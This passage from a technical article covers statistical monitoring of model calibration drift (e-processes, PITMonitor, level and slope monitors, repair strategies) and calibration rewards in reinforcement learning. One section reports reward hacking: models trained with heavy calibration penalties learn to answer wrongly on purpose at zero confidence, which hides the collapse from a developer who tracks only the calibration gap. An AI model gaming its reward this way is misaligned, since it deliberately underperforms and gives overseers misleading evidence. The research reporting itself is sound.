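Running each test on all the labels collected since launch makes successive results more alike, which slows the growth in false alarms but doesn't stop it. If each test adds the same amount of new data, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 19 percent after 10 tests and 37 percent after 100, and it keeps rising toward certainty. When Li used a repeated test to watch for a changed grader, 16 of its 60 alarms came before the grader had changed.

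A developer can instead use the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5 percent among all the planned tests. For daily tests over a year, each test would use a level of about 0.014 percent. This keeps the total chance of a false alarm during the year below 5 percent, but it makes each test much less sensitive, and the 5 percent limit doesn't cover tests run after the year ends.

### An e-process for overconfidence

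An e-process allows a check after every label. It works like a betting game. A gambler starts with a wealth of 1 and bets that the model is overconfident. Before each verdict arrives, the gambler chooses a stake $\lambda_i$, and the verdict then multiplies the wealth by $1 + \lambda_i(p_i - y_i)$. After $n$ answers the wealth is

$$W_n = \prod_{i=1}^{n}\bigl(1 + \lambda_i\,(p_i - y_i)\bigr)$$

A wrong answer increases the wealth and a right one reduces it. The expected value of the factor is 1 if the answer's chance of being right equals the confidence $p_i$, and below 1 if the model is underconfident, so the gambler can't expect to profit unless the model is overconfident. The stake may depend on earlier verdicts but not on the current one. It can't exceed $1/(1-p_i)$, because with a larger stake a right answer would make the wealth negative. *Estimating means of bounded random variables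 by betting* (2020) uses the same kind of product to test the mean of a bounded quantity, and proves that every fair game of this kind has the same form.

The monitor raises an alarm when the wealth reaches 20. If the model isn't overconfident, Ville's inequality limits the chance of this ever happening to 1 in 20. To see why, suppose the gambler stops on reaching 20. The game offers no expected profit, so the average final wealth is at most 1. If more than 1 in 20 games reached 20, those games alone would push the average above 1. *Game-theoretic statistics and safe anytime-valid inference* (2022) recounts that Ville thought of this as a gambler's small chance of winning a casino's entire capital.

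The limit holds however often the developer checks and however long the monitoring lasts. *The Exact Ville Identity with Applications to E-Values* (2026) shows that the real chance of a false alarm is lower over a limited period, so an alarm at 20 is slightly more cautious than necessary.

### How many labels an alarm takes

Suppose a model reports a confidence of 0.90 for every answer but gets only 80 percent right. The best fixed stake makes the logarithm of the wealth grow as fast as possible on average, a criterion that *Hypothesis testing with e-values* (2024) traces to work by Kelly in 1956. For confidence $p$ and true accuracy $q$, that stake is

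$$\lambda^* = \frac{p - q}{p(1-p)}$$

Here it is 0.10/0.09, or 1.11. Each right answer multiplies the wealth by 0.89 and each wrong one doubles it, so the logarithm grows on average by

$$0.8 \ln 0.889 + 0.2 \ln 2 = 0.0444$$

The wealth has to grow from 1 to 20, and the natural logarithm of 20 is 3.00, so an alarm takes about 3.00/0.0444, or 67, labeled answers on average. *On Stopping Times of Power-one Sequential Tests* (Agrawal, Ram and Ramdas, 2025) proves that no test with the same guarantee can need fewer on average. In practice the alarm takes a few more, because the last wrong answer usually pushes the wealth past 20.

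If the model gets 88 percent right, the best stake is 0.22, the growth rate is 0.0021, and an alarm takes about 1,425 labeled answers. The gap is a fifth as large, but detecting it takes 21 times as many labels. At a random audit rate of 5 percent, the product would have to give about 1,350 answers before the larger gap was detected and 28,500 before the smaller one was.

A single one-sided test at the 5 percent level needs similar numbers, about 70 and 1,470 answers, for an 80 percent chance of detecting the same gaps. Being able to check at any time therefore adds little to the average number of answers needed, although an unlucky run can take much longer.

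The developer doesn't know the true accuracy in advance, so the stake may be wrong. The table shows the average number of labels before an alarm.

| True accuracy | Stake 1.11 | Stake 0.22 | Half the wealth on each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 67 | 162 | At most about 83 |
| 0.88 | Usually never | 1,425 | At most about 1,755 |

With the large stake and an accuracy of 0.88, the gambler loses more on right answers than wrong answers bring in, so the wealth shrinks even though the model is overconfident. A stake that is too small only delays the alarm. Splitting the wealth between two stakes works in both cases, because the average of two e-processes is also an e-process, and one half only has to grow to 40 for the average to reach 20. *Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting* also describes stakes that adapt to the data so far.

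A long period of good calibration also delays the alarm. At a stake of 1.11, the logarithm of the wealth falls by about 0.037 per answer while the model is calibrated. After 500 calibrated answers, the gambler has about a hundred-millionth of the original wealth. If accuracy then drops to 80 percent, the alarm takes about 480 answers instead of 67. If the drop comes after 5,000 calibrated answers, the alarm takes about 4,200.

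The monitor can avoid most of this delay by dividing the initial wealth among many games that start at different times. If the game starting at answer $\tau$ gets a share of $1/(\tau(\tau+1))$, the shares add up to 1 and the 5 percent limit still holds. A game that starts just after 5,000 calibrated answers has a tiny share, which must grow by a factor of about 500 million to raise an alarm. This takes only about 450 answers because the game has no earlier losses to recover.

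### Calibrated or merely unchanged

The e-process above tests the hypothesis that the model is not overconfident. To detect drift, a developer has to test the hypothesis that calibration hasn't changed. The two tests should give different results for some models.

| Earlier gap | Current gap | Test for overconfidence | Test for change |
|---|---|---|---|
| +0.10 | +0.10 | Alarm | No alarm |
| −0.10 | 0 | No alarm | Alarm |
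| 0 | +0.10 | Alarm | Alarm |

The choice depends on how the developer set the threshold for acting on an answer. A threshold based on costs requires calibrated confidence figures. If the developer instead chose the threshold using a labeled sample, a constant gap does no harm, but a change in the gap can cause harm.

An e-process can also test against a known starting gap, or allow a tolerance of the kind Valentin recommends. The factor becomes $1 + \lambda(p_i - y_i - \varepsilon)$, where $\varepsilon$ is the gap the developer accepts. A tolerance matters more in continuous monitoring than in a single test because the sample keeps growing. However, it slows detection. With confidence of 0.90, accuracy of 0.80 and a tolerance of 0.05, an alarm takes about 330 labels, compared with 67 without the tolerance.

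The 5 percent limit also assumes that each answer's chance of being right, given everything that came before, is at least its confidence. This is a stricter condition than calibration on average. Suppose a model reports 0.90 for all questions but is right on 95 percent of easy ones and 85 percent of hard ones. It is calibrated over a month with equal numbers of each, but if one customer sends 500 hard questions in a row, the wealth can rise to 20. Xie argues that runs like this are normal for deployed language models, because users adapt to earlier answers and later prompts depend on earlier ones. Short runs have less effect if auditors label a random selection from each week in random order.

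### PITMonitor

Farran (2026), in *When Your Model Stops Working*, presents PITMonitor, which tests only whether calibration has changed. It suits models that forecast a number with a range around it, such as tomorrow's temperature. For each new outcome it goes through four steps:

1. It computes the probability integral transform (PIT), the share of the forecast distribution that lies below the actual outcome. If the forecast is 20 degrees with a standard deviation of 2 and the temperature reaches 22, the value is 0.84. For a calibrated model these values spread evenly between 0 and 1. If the forecast ranges are too narrow, they pile up at both ends.
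2. It ranks the new value among all values so far. As long as their distribution stays the same, the newest value is equally likely to have any rank, even if the model has always been badly calibrated. PITMonitor adds a small random amount and divides by the number of values, which gives a figure between 0 and 1.
3. It bets on where that figure will fall, using a histogram of earlier figures with 100 bins. A bin that has received 3 percent of the figures, instead of the expected 1 percent, triples the wealth if the next figure lands there.
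4. It combines games that start at every possible time, with the shares $1/(\tau(\tau+1))$ described above, and raises an alarm at a total of 20.

The last step takes little computation. If $e_t$ is the newest factor and $w_t$ the share of the game that starts now, the total is

$$M_t = e_t\,(M_{t-1} + w_t)$$

After an alarm, PITMonitor also estimates when the change began.

Farran tested it on 10,000 simulated streams for each of three kinds of change. Each stream had 2,500 outcomes before the change and 2,500 after. The table compares it with ADWIN, a common drift detector that adjusts the length of its comparison window. Delays are averages, measured in outcomes.

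| Change | PITMonitor, delay | ADWIN, delay | PITMonitor, error in estimated start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sudden, everywhere | 77 | 27 | 1.2 |
| Gradual, everywhere | 189 | 27 | 6.8 |
| Local, spreading in three steps | 1,919 | 115 | 1,839 |

PITMonitor gave a false alarm in 3.8 percent of runs and detected the change in all the others. ADWIN did better on every measure, with false alarms in 0.9 percent of runs, but it has no guarantee for streams of unlimited length. Several other detectors were useless with their default settings. Page–Hinkley, for example, gave a false alarm in 99.6 percent of runs.

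PITMonitor should have an advantage over error-based detectors when calibration changes but the error rate doesn't, for example when a model becomes more confident without becoming more accurate. The three simulated changes don't test this case, because they altered the relation between inputs and outcomes, which error-based detectors can also pick up.

Local drift takes longer to detect because it affects only some of the forecasts at first. Each new value also joins the set that later values are ranked against, so after a change the new pattern gradually becomes part of the reference and the signal fades. A long stable period makes this worse, because the histogram has become almost flat and many new values are needed to change its shape. The signal from small or late drift may therefore fade before it raises an alarm. Farran suggests using fewer bins or resetting the histogram from time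 to time.

An alarm doesn't show whether calibration became better or worse, so the developer has to compare the PIT values from before and after the change. The guarantee assumes that the values are independent and have the same distribution until the change. Regular differences between weekday and weekend questions could break that assumption.

### Adapting PITMonitor to right-or-wrong outcomes

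The ordinary PIT gives too little information when a language model's answer is either right or wrong, because every right answer gets a value of 1 and every wrong answer gets $1 - p$. Farran notes that random tie-breaking keeps the ranks valid when values repeat, but the monitor would still react to any change in accuracy. If confidence and accuracy both fell from 0.90 to 0.70, the share of values at 1 would also fall, and the monitor could raise an alarm even though the model was still calibrated.

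A randomized PIT solves this problem. For an answer with confidence $p$, the monitor draws a random number between 0 and $1-p$ if the answer is wrong, and between $1-p$ and 1 if it is right. At 0.90 confidence, wrong answers get values in the bottom tenth of the range. A calibrated model gets 10 percent of these answers wrong, so its values are spread evenly. The same holds at every other confidence level, so the values stay evenly spread when the model's confidence and accuracy fall together.

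If accuracy at 0.90 confidence falls to 80 percent, the bottom tenth of the range receives 20 percent of the values, twice its normal share, and the rest receives 0.89 times its normal share. These factors match the worked example, so a bettor who knew the new pattern would again need about 67 answers. PITMonitor takes longer because it has to estimate the pattern from the ranks.

Because of the random draws, two teams with the same verdicts could get alarms on different days. Storing the random seed makes a result repeatable. A change in the mix of questions can also set off an alarm if the model is overconfident on some topics and underconfident on others, even when its calibration on each topic is unchanged.

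### A monitor that separates level from slope

Overconfidence can take two forms, and they need different repairs. Xu (2026), in *Which Loans, Not How Many*, describes both with a model that banks use for risk forecasts:

$$P(y=1) = \sigma\bigl(\alpha + \beta \,\text{logit}(p)\bigr)$$

The logit is the logarithm of the odds, and $\sigma$ converts log-odds back into a probability. The intercept $\alpha$ raises or lowers all the log-odds by the same amount, and the slope $\beta$ stretches or compresses them. Perfect calibration means $\alpha = 0$ and $\beta = 1$. If $\alpha = 0$ and $\beta = 0.5$, events forecast at 0.90 happen 75 percent of the time and events forecast at 0.10 happen 25 percent of the time. If the model makes equal numbers of these forecasts, its signed gap is zero, even though both are too extreme.

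Xu's example is a model that predicts which mortgage borrowers will repay their loans early. When interest rates fall, many more people refinance, so the level of early repayments rises suddenly. The bank also wants to know whether the model still identifies the right borrowers. Xu's slope monitor takes the number of early repayments each month as given and checks only which loans were repaid early.

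An example with two loans shows how this removes the level. Suppose the borrowers' odds of early repayment are 1 and 3, and exactly one of them repays early. With a slope of 1, the chance that the borrower with odds of 3 is the one who repaid is 3/(1+3), or 75 percent. If falling rates double both odds, the chance is 6/(2+6), which is still 75 percent. With a slope of 0.5, it would be 63 percent. Each month, the monitor takes the ratio of such probabilities under different slopes, and it multiplies these ratios across months to form an e-process.

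The slope monitor doesn't measure the level, so a separate monitor tracks it. Xu ran both on a sample of Freddie Mac mortgages, with 20,000 loans each month. In the final test, from January 2016 to August 2025, the level monitor crossed its threshold in January 2018, both for a model that Xu retrained every year and for one left unchanged since 2015. The slope monitor never crossed 20 for either model. If only the level monitor raised an alarm, as here, the bank would adjust the level. After a slope alarm, it would review how the scores relate to outcomes.

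The slope monitor tests whether the slope has fallen below a limit, not whether calibration is perfect. The main model's slope was already 0.759 when monitoring began, and the limit was 0.646. Another of Xu's rules looks for any change in slope, and it found a decline in the unchanged model in April 2018. That rule has a weaker guarantee against false alarms. If the slope stays constant, it gives a false alarm no more often than once every 20 months on average, whereas the main slope monitor has at most a 5 percent chance of ever giving one.

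Xu also checked how much of the usual monthly variation in AUROC comes from a changing slope. In simulations that kept the slope constant but used the real loans and repayment counts, the variance of AUROC was 78 percent of its variance in the real data from 2004 to 2015. A dip in monthly AUROC is therefore weak evidence that a model has become worse.

Ignoring the level can make detection very slow. In simulations where the slope fell from 1 to 0.55 over a year, a restarted version of the slope monitor typically took 45 months to raise an alarm. A simpler monitor took 16 months, but it also raised an alarm in 81 percent of simulations in which only the level had changed substantially. For a language model, the level matters at least as much as the slope, because a general rise in overconfidence directly changes the level. A developer who used only the slope monitor could miss a large calibration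 gap.

### What each repair changes

After an alarm, a developer can recalibrate the confidence figures, choose a new threshold for acting on answers, or retrain the model.

| Repair | Confidence figures | The model's answers | Answers sent to staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recalibration | Change | Stay the same | Change if the threshold stays the same |
| New threshold | Stay the same | Stay the same | Change |
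| Retraining | Can change | Can change | Can change |

How to recalibrate depends on the error. Correcting a level error requires shifting the log-odds, and correcting a slope error requires stretching or compressing them. With two options, temperature scaling changes only the slope, so a temperature of 2 corrects a slope of 0.5, but no temperature can correct a level error. A single adjustment also can't fix a model that is overconfident in history and underconfident in medicine.

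A new threshold sends more answers to people, which restores accuracy among the answers the system still acts on. This works only if confidence still separates right answers from wrong ones. Neither of these two repairs improves the model's own answers. If users ask about a new product that the training data didn't cover, only retraining or another source of information can do that. A retrained model needs a new calibration check and a new threshold, because the old ones were based on the previous model.

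### An experiment with nine strategies

Brom and Weigang compared such repairs in an experiment with a preregistered main test. The typed decision model Laya identified what users wanted from a digital assistant. It acted alone on high-confidence answers, with a target accuracy of 95 percent for those answers. Staff labeled everything else, plus a random 5 percent of the answers that Laya acted on.

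Each simulated stream had 9,000 requests, and the change came somewhere between requests 3,000 and 5,000, either at once or gradually. Brom and Weigang tried three changes:

- Requests on five topics missing from the training data began to arrive. Without any repair, accuracy among accepted answers fell by 6.0 points.
- The language changed from Portuguese to English. Accuracy hardly moved, so this change was harmless.
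- Two pairs of intents swapped labels, so some answers that had been right became wrong. Accuracy fell by 9.5 points.

The strategy under test, a Bayesian retraining loop, estimated accuracy from the audited answers, retrained the model when that accuracy was very probably below 95 percent, kept the new version only if it was probably better, and then chose a new threshold. Three other strategies used standard detectors (DDM, ADWIN and Page–Hinkley) to decide when to retrain, and one retrained after every 3,000 requests. Adaptive conformal inference and Learn then Test only moved the threshold. Another strategy only recalibrated, and the last did nothing. For each change, the table shows the share of subsequent 500-request windows with true accuracy below 95 percent, averaged over 60 streams.

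| Strategy | New topics | New language | Swapped labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| No repair | 94% | 3% | 96% |
| Retraining loop | 86% | 0% | 93% |
| Retraining every 3,000 requests | 83% | 26% | 62% |
| DDM | 91% | 8% | 65% |
| ADWIN | 88% | 3% | 96% |
| Page–Hinkley | 93% | 5% | 77% |
| Adaptive conformal inference | 94% | 3% | 95% |
| Recalibration only | 57% | 0% | 38% |
| New threshold in every window (Learn then Test) | 37% | 0% | 21% |

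The retraining loop failed its registered test. To pass, it needed a lower total of reviews and wrong actions than regular retraining under at least two of the three changes, with each wrong action counted as ten reviews. Its total was lower only after the harmless language change, when it avoided unnecessary retraining, while regular retraining left a quarter of the windows below the target.

Resetting the threshold in every window worked best under both harmful changes. It also had the lowest cost, at 0.67 reviews per request for new topics and 0.77 for swapped labels, compared with 0.76 and 0.83 for the loop. But it needed 302 and 572 labels per 1,000 requests, compared with 110 and 133 for the loop. Most of the labels used for resetting came from requests that the system no longer handled alone. With swapped labels, staff decided about 550 of every 1,000 requests.

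This comparison was exploratory. Brom and Weigang hadn't chosen resetting the threshold as the main competitor because it had come last in the tuning runs, which used shorter streams. Even resetting left more than a third of the windows below the target when new topics arrived, so a team that must meet a 95 percent guarantee can't rely on it alone.

### Why the retraining loop reacted too late

The loop's first retraining typically came 1,924 requests after the new topics appeared and 2,792 after the labels changed. Each window had only about 25 audited answers, and the loop required 99 percent certainty that accuracy was below the target.

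A better statistical test would not have helped much with so few labels. Suppose accuracy among accepted answers falls to 90 percent. A test of the 95 percent target with a 5 percent false-alarm limit then needs at least 145 audited answers on average, according to the formula of Agrawal and colleagues. At 25 audited answers per window, that takes almost six windows, or 2,900 requests. Auditing 20 percent of accepted answers instead of 5 percent would reduce the delay to about 725 requests.

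Brom and Weigang also replaced parts of the loop one at a time. Keeping every retrained model lowered the cost under both harmful changes, so the loop's check had been rejecting useful models. The loop's method for choosing a new threshold was even weaker. The recent labels came mostly from hard requests that staff had handled, and the method could pick a low threshold that qualified by chance. Using Learn then Test for this step reduced the share of windows below the target by 22 points when labels swapped.

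Recalibration worked better when old data lost weight faster. In the main experiment, each window's labels counted for 90 percent as much as those from the window after it. Reducing this to 80 percent lowered the share of windows below the target from 57 to 26 percent for new topics and from 38 to 22 percent for swapped labels. The cost fell in both cases, but it rose slightly on streams with no harmful change, because the system had less data to work with and sent more requests to staff.

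### From alarm to repair

An alarm shows that the data no longer fit the hypothesis, but not why. The questions, the model, the elicitation method or the grader may have changed, and an anchor set can rule out the grader as the cause. If a stricter grader caused the alarm and the developer responds by retraining the model, the new model may be worse and the alarm will return.

Finding the cause takes time, so it makes sense for the developer to start with a quick, reversible step, such as raising the threshold or sending a whole category of questions to staff. Xie also lists using a fallback system, running an audit and suspending a feature as possible responses, and warns that earlier calibration guarantees may no longer apply after a change. Where underconfidence does no harm, Valentin recommends making all forecasts less certain until they pass the test. This is safe but makes the forecasts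 less useful.

The developer then needs fresh labels to decide on a repair. The gap measured at the alarm tends to be too large, because the alarm goes off just after an unusually bad run of answers. An ordinary 95 percent interval computed then has the same problem. A confidence sequence avoids it by running a separate e-process for every possible value of the gap and keeping the values whose e-process still has wealth below the alarm level. This interval is valid at any time, including when the alarm goes off, but it is wider.

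If only the mix of topics has shifted and accuracy within each topic is unchanged, retraining on the same material probably won't help much, and the developer may need a separate threshold or adjustment for each topic. If confidence has become too high by a similar amount everywhere, recalibration is enough. If the model no longer separates right answers from wrong ones, a new threshold will send almost everything to staff until a better model is available. A company that rents a language model through an interface usually can't retrain it, but it can change the prompt, supply newer documents or switch to another version.

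After a repair, the monitor has to start again with a wealth of 1 and use only labels that played no part in the repair. Each restart has a false-alarm chance of up to 5 percent, so the expected number of false alarms over ten restarts is up to 0.5. Raising the alarm level from 20 to 100 lowers the chance to at most 1 percent per restart, but increases the number of labels in the worked example from 67 to about 104.

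## Calibration as a training reward

A developer who finds a calibration gap can train the model to report better confidence figures instead of correcting them afterwards. Many current models learn by reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, such as math problems. The model writes several attempts at each problem, and a program gives each attempt a reward, normally 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Training then makes the attempts with above-average rewards more likely. Since 2025, several groups have added a reward for calibrated confidence. This has narrowed the gap in most tests, but a small gap is weaker evidence about a model trained to have one.

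### How a right-or-wrong reward affects confidence

If an answer is right with probability $p$, its expected reward is $p$ whether the model's stated confidence is 60 percent or 100 percent, so training does not correct inaccurate confidence. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B with this reward on questions that require facts from several paragraphs. Afterwards, its accuracy was 63 percent, its ECE and Brier score were both 0.37, and its AUROC was 0.50. A model with the same accuracy would get these scores if it gave every answer 100 percent confidence.

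The ECE had nevertheless fallen, from 0.53 before training, because accuracy had risen by 23 points. On six question sets from other domains, where accuracy hardly changed, the ECE rose from 0.40 to 0.46. The apparent effect of reinforcement learning on calibration therefore depends partly on how much it improves accuracy on the test questions.

Token probabilities behave differently from stated confidence because training changes them directly. If a model answers a training question correctly in 60 percent of its attempts, the reward pushes that share toward 100 percent. This does no harm on that question, since the answer is right, but on a new question the model may assign an equally high probability to a wrong answer.

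Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, measured both kinds of confidence in Qwen3-8B. They trained it with GRPO, a common form of reinforcement learning that compares several attempts at the same problem. Average confidence from token probabilities rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98 during training. The table gives averages over five sets of competition math problems.

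| Confidence figure | Accuracy | ECE | Error in overconfident bins | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability, before | 49.0% | 0.311 | 0.312 | 0.796 |
| Token probability, after | 60.4% | 0.248 | 0.362 | 0.749 |
| Stated, before | 46.4% | 0.435 | 0.426 | 0.609 |
| Stated, after | 57.4% | 0.372 | 0.363 | 0.532 |

Ma and colleagues conclude that training made overconfidence worse, but only the error in overconfident bins supports this, and only for token probabilities. This error is also hard to interpret. The printed formula defines it as one part of the ECE, so it should never exceed the ECE, but in several cases it does. The researchers probably averaged over only the answers in overconfident bins, and that average can rise even when fewer answers are overconfident. The fall in AUROC is clearer evidence of harm, because it shows that with both methods, confidence separated right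 from wrong answers less well after training.

They also offer a proof that this reward drives a model to put all its probability on a single response, but it shows only that doing so is one of the best strategies. A model that splits its probability between two correct responses earns just as much.

In *Know When You're Wrong*, Xie, Liu and Yao (2026) compared three ways of training Qwen3-4B on the same data: supervised tuning, in which the model learns to reproduce example answers; GRPO; and DPO, which trains on pairs of better and worse answers. The figures are averages over seven tasks.

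| Version | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 78.2% | 0.163 | 0.806 |
| Supervised tuning | 82.0% | 0.034 | 0.879 |
| GRPO | 80.6% | 0.135 | 0.809 |
| DPO | 81.3% | 0.117 | 0.785 |

According to the paper's summary, GRPO and DPO made confidence less reliable, but both lowered the ECE, and only DPO lowered the AUROC. The original model had already been trained with reinforcement learning, so the experiment is better evidence that supervised tuning can repair calibration than that reinforcement learning damages it. Supervised tuning minimizes the logarithmic loss of each token, which is a proper scoring rule. That may also be why base models are better calibrated than the assistants built from them. However, the training data covered the same seven tasks as the test, so the 0.034 result is weak evidence about calibration on other questions.

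Tuning made confidence thresholds more useful. Xie and colleagues had the model look up documents whenever its confidence fell below a threshold. When they raised the threshold from 0.1 to 0.9, the original model's lookup rate rose only from 25 to 31 percent, because most of its confidence scores were close to 0 or 1. The tuned model's rate rose from 2 to 84 percent.

### The RLCR reward

Damani and colleagues proposed a reward called RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards). The model gives an answer and a confidence $q$, and the reward is the outcome $y$ minus the squared error of the confidence:

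$$R = y - (q - y)^2$$

A right answer at 0.9 earns 0.99. A wrong answer costs 0.81 at a confidence of 0.9 but only 0.01 at 0.1. The expected squared error is $(q-p)^2 + p(1-p)$, as the proof for the Brier score showed, so the expected reward is

$$E[R] = p - (q-p)^2 - p(1-p) = p^2 - (q-p)^2$$

The expected reward is highest when the model reports $q = p$, where it equals $p^2$. Since $p^2$ grows with $p$, the model also does best to give the answer most likely to be right. An answer with an 80 percent chance of being right has an expected reward of 0.64, compared with 0.25 for one with a 50 percent chance.

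RLCR still rewards accuracy, but it rewards the same improvement less when the model's chance of success is low. Raising that chance from 0.1 to 0.2 adds 0.10 to a right-or-wrong reward but only 0.03 to the RLCR reward. Raising it from 0.8 to 0.9 adds 0.10 to the right-or-wrong reward and 0.17 to the RLCR reward. RLCR may therefore give a model less incentive to improve on very hard problems.

*On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) connects such rewards to the proposal by Kalai and colleagues to state a confidence threshold in each question. Suppose there is a bet for every threshold $t$ from 0 to 1, which gains $1-t$ if the answer is right and loses $t$ if it is wrong. The bet has a positive expected value when $p$ is above $t$. Stating a confidence of $q$ amounts to taking all the bets with thresholds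 below $q$. Adding up these bets and doubling the total gives $2q - q^2$ for a right answer and $-q^2$ for a wrong one, which is the RLCR reward. The expected reward is highest when $q = p$, because overstating confidence adds bets with negative expected value and understating it leaves out bets with positive expected value.

The next table shows RLCR's results for the model trained on multi-paragraph questions. The "separate classifier" is a second model trained to predict whether the first model's answers were right.

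| Training | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC | Accuracy, other domains | ECE, other domains | AUROC, other domains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right-or-wrong reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| The same, with a separate classifier | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 53.9% | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

RLCR almost removed the calibration error in the training domain while lowering accuracy by about one point. In other domains it more than halved the error, to an ECE of 0.21, which is still large. The pattern was similar after training on math problems, with an ECE of 0.10 on math and 0.25 elsewhere. In other domains the model also gave high confidence to several answers that couldn't all be right.

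The prompt for RLCR tells the model to reason about its uncertainty before stating its confidence, so this reasoning, rather than the reward, might explain the better calibration. Damani and colleagues tested this by removing the reasoning from the RLCR model, which raised its ECE from 0.03 to 0.09. Adding the same reasoning to the model trained with the right-or-wrong reward lowered its ECE only from 0.37 to 0.34. Most of the improvement therefore came from the reward.

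### Rewards that pay for wrong answers

RLCR needs its outcome term because, without it, the expected reward for an honest report is $-p(1-p)$, which is highest when $p$ is 0 or 1. A model could then get the top score by deliberately answering wrongly and reporting zero confidence.

Even with the outcome term, a calibration penalty can be too heavy. If the squared error counts double, an honest report earns $2p^2 - p$ on average. If a logarithmic penalty replaces the squared error, a right answer earns $1 + \ln q$, a wrong one earns $\ln(1-q)$, and an honest report earns

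$$p + p\ln p + (1-p)\ln(1-p)$$

A deliberately wrong answer at zero confidence earns 0 under all three rules.

| Chance of a right answer | RLCR | Squared error counted double | Logarithmic penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.72 | 0.57 |
| 0.7 | 0.49 | 0.28 | 0.09 |
| 0.6 | 0.36 | 0.12 | −0.07 |
| 0.4 | 0.16 | −0.08 | −0.27 |
| 0.2 | 0.04 | −0.12 | −0.30 |

Wherever the entry is negative, the model earns more reward by being wrong on purpose. This happens below 0.50 with the double penalty and below about 0.65 with the logarithmic penalty. Damani and colleagues pointed out this flaw in the logarithmic penalty, which has no upper limit, and showed that any proper scoring rule with bounded penalties is safe if the reward for a right answer is large enough.

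Tan and colleagues found that real models do learn this trick. They trained Qwen 2.5 3B with different rewards on several datasets. These included DeepMath, a set of math problems, and a set of questions about texts, some of which were missing.

| Reward | Text questions, easy | Medium | Hard | DeepMath, easy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right-or-wrong | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% | 53.1% |
| RLCR | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% | 51.1% |
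| Squared error counted double | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% | 0.0% |
| Logarithmic penalty | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% | 0.0% |
| Logarithmic penalty, times 0.19 | 62.7% | 42.0% | 20.9% | 53.3% |
| Squared error only | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

On the text questions, the two heavy penalties reduced accuracy proportionally more on hard questions than on easy ones, as the formulas predict. Some models ended up answering "Unknown" with a confidence of 0. Multiplying the logarithmic penalty by 0.19 removed the problem, because a deliberately wrong answer then gets a higher reward than a real attempt only when the chance of success is tiny.

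A model that collapses in this way has zero average confidence and zero accuracy, so its calibration gap is also zero. A developer who tracked only the gap would mistake the collapse for successful training.

The formulas show when a wrong answer earns more reward, but not whether training will lead a model to give one. On another set of math problems, doubling the squared error barely changed accuracy on the hard problems (31.9 percent, compared with 32.3 percent), even though the average chance of success was well below one half. That average may combine problems the model nearly always solves with others it almost never does, which would leave little room for accuracy to fall.

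Training with a reward can lower accuracy even if the reward never favors wrong answers. Tan and colleagues designed rewards that punish overconfidence more than underconfidence, or the reverse, and the trained models' confidence mostly shifted as intended. But with the reward that punished overconfidence most, which never favors wrong answers, accuracy on the easy DeepMath problems dropped from 53 to 33 percent.

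Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully*, found a similar collapse when they rewarded a small neural network for giving up in a maze, rather than for calibration. The network received a reward of 1 for reaching the goal, 0.4 for going to a safe square nearby, and 0 for hitting a wall or running out of time. Every maze had a solution, but after a few training steps with standard methods, the network went to the safe square every time. This collapse always occurred when the reward for the safe square was 0.3 or more, while at 0.1 the network almost never went there.

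The network fails because it starts out unskilled. As long as it reaches the goal less than 40 percent of the time, giving up earns more reward, and once it always gives up it gets no more practice. A heavy calibration penalty can cause the same failure. Suppose a model could learn to solve 80 percent of some problems but solves only 40 percent at the start. With the logarithmic penalty, an honest attempt earns −0.27 on average and a deliberate error earns 0, so the model may stop trying long before it is skilled enough for an honest attempt to earn more.

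Arora and colleagues avoid the collapse by rewarding the log probabilities of succeeding and of avoiding an error, which keeps the training signal strong even when success is rare. On AIME, a difficult math competition, their most cautious setting reduced wrong answers from 79.1 to 8.9 percent of attempts and lowered accuracy by only 3.1 points. However, the model learns to decline without stating a probability, so there is no confidence figure from which to calculate a gap.

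### Separate rewards for the answer and the confidence

Ma and colleagues argue that the goals of accuracy and calibration conflict when they share a single reward. In an overconfident model, right answers tend to have higher confidence than wrong ones, so training that favors right answers also raises confidence, while the calibration term lowers it. Their method, DCPO, rewards the two parts of each reply separately. The reasoning and answer get the usual reward of 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The stated confidence gets a higher reward the closer it is to a target that combines whether that attempt was right with the share of right answers among all attempts at the problem.

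On the five sets of math problems, DCPO had an accuracy of 60.8 percent and an ECE of 0.128, compared with 56.5 percent and 0.139 for RLCR. Some of this difference may be due to chance. On the 2024 AIME, RLCR was about 7 points less accurate than plain GRPO, but that is a difference of about two problems, since the competition has only 30.

A later comparison, *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026), didn't find the same advantage. It trained the same base model with both methods and tested it on eight sets of math problems and eight sets of other questions. On math, accuracy was 65.3 percent with RLCR, 64.7 with DCPO and 64.2 with a right-or-wrong reward. DCPO's ECE was slightly lower on math (0.122 compared with 0.145) and slightly higher on the other questions (0.324 compared with 0.312). These results and the small accuracy losses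 that Damani and colleagues report suggest that RLCR reduces accuracy little or not at all on most tasks.

DCPO's confidence reward is also flawed because it uses absolute error. Suppose a model solves a problem in 80 percent of its attempts and can't distinguish the right ones from the wrong ones. If the target gives equal weight to the attempt's own outcome and the overall share, it is 0.9 for right attempts and 0.4 for wrong ones. Reporting 0.8, the true success rate, misses the target by 0.16 on average, while reporting 0.9 misses it by only 0.10, so the model gets a higher reward for overstating its confidence. Ma and colleagues prove that separate training gives correct confidence figures, but the proof assumes a proper scoring rule, and absolute error isn't one. The low ECE in their tests suggests that the flaw does limited harm in practice.

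### Confidence values that the model never tries

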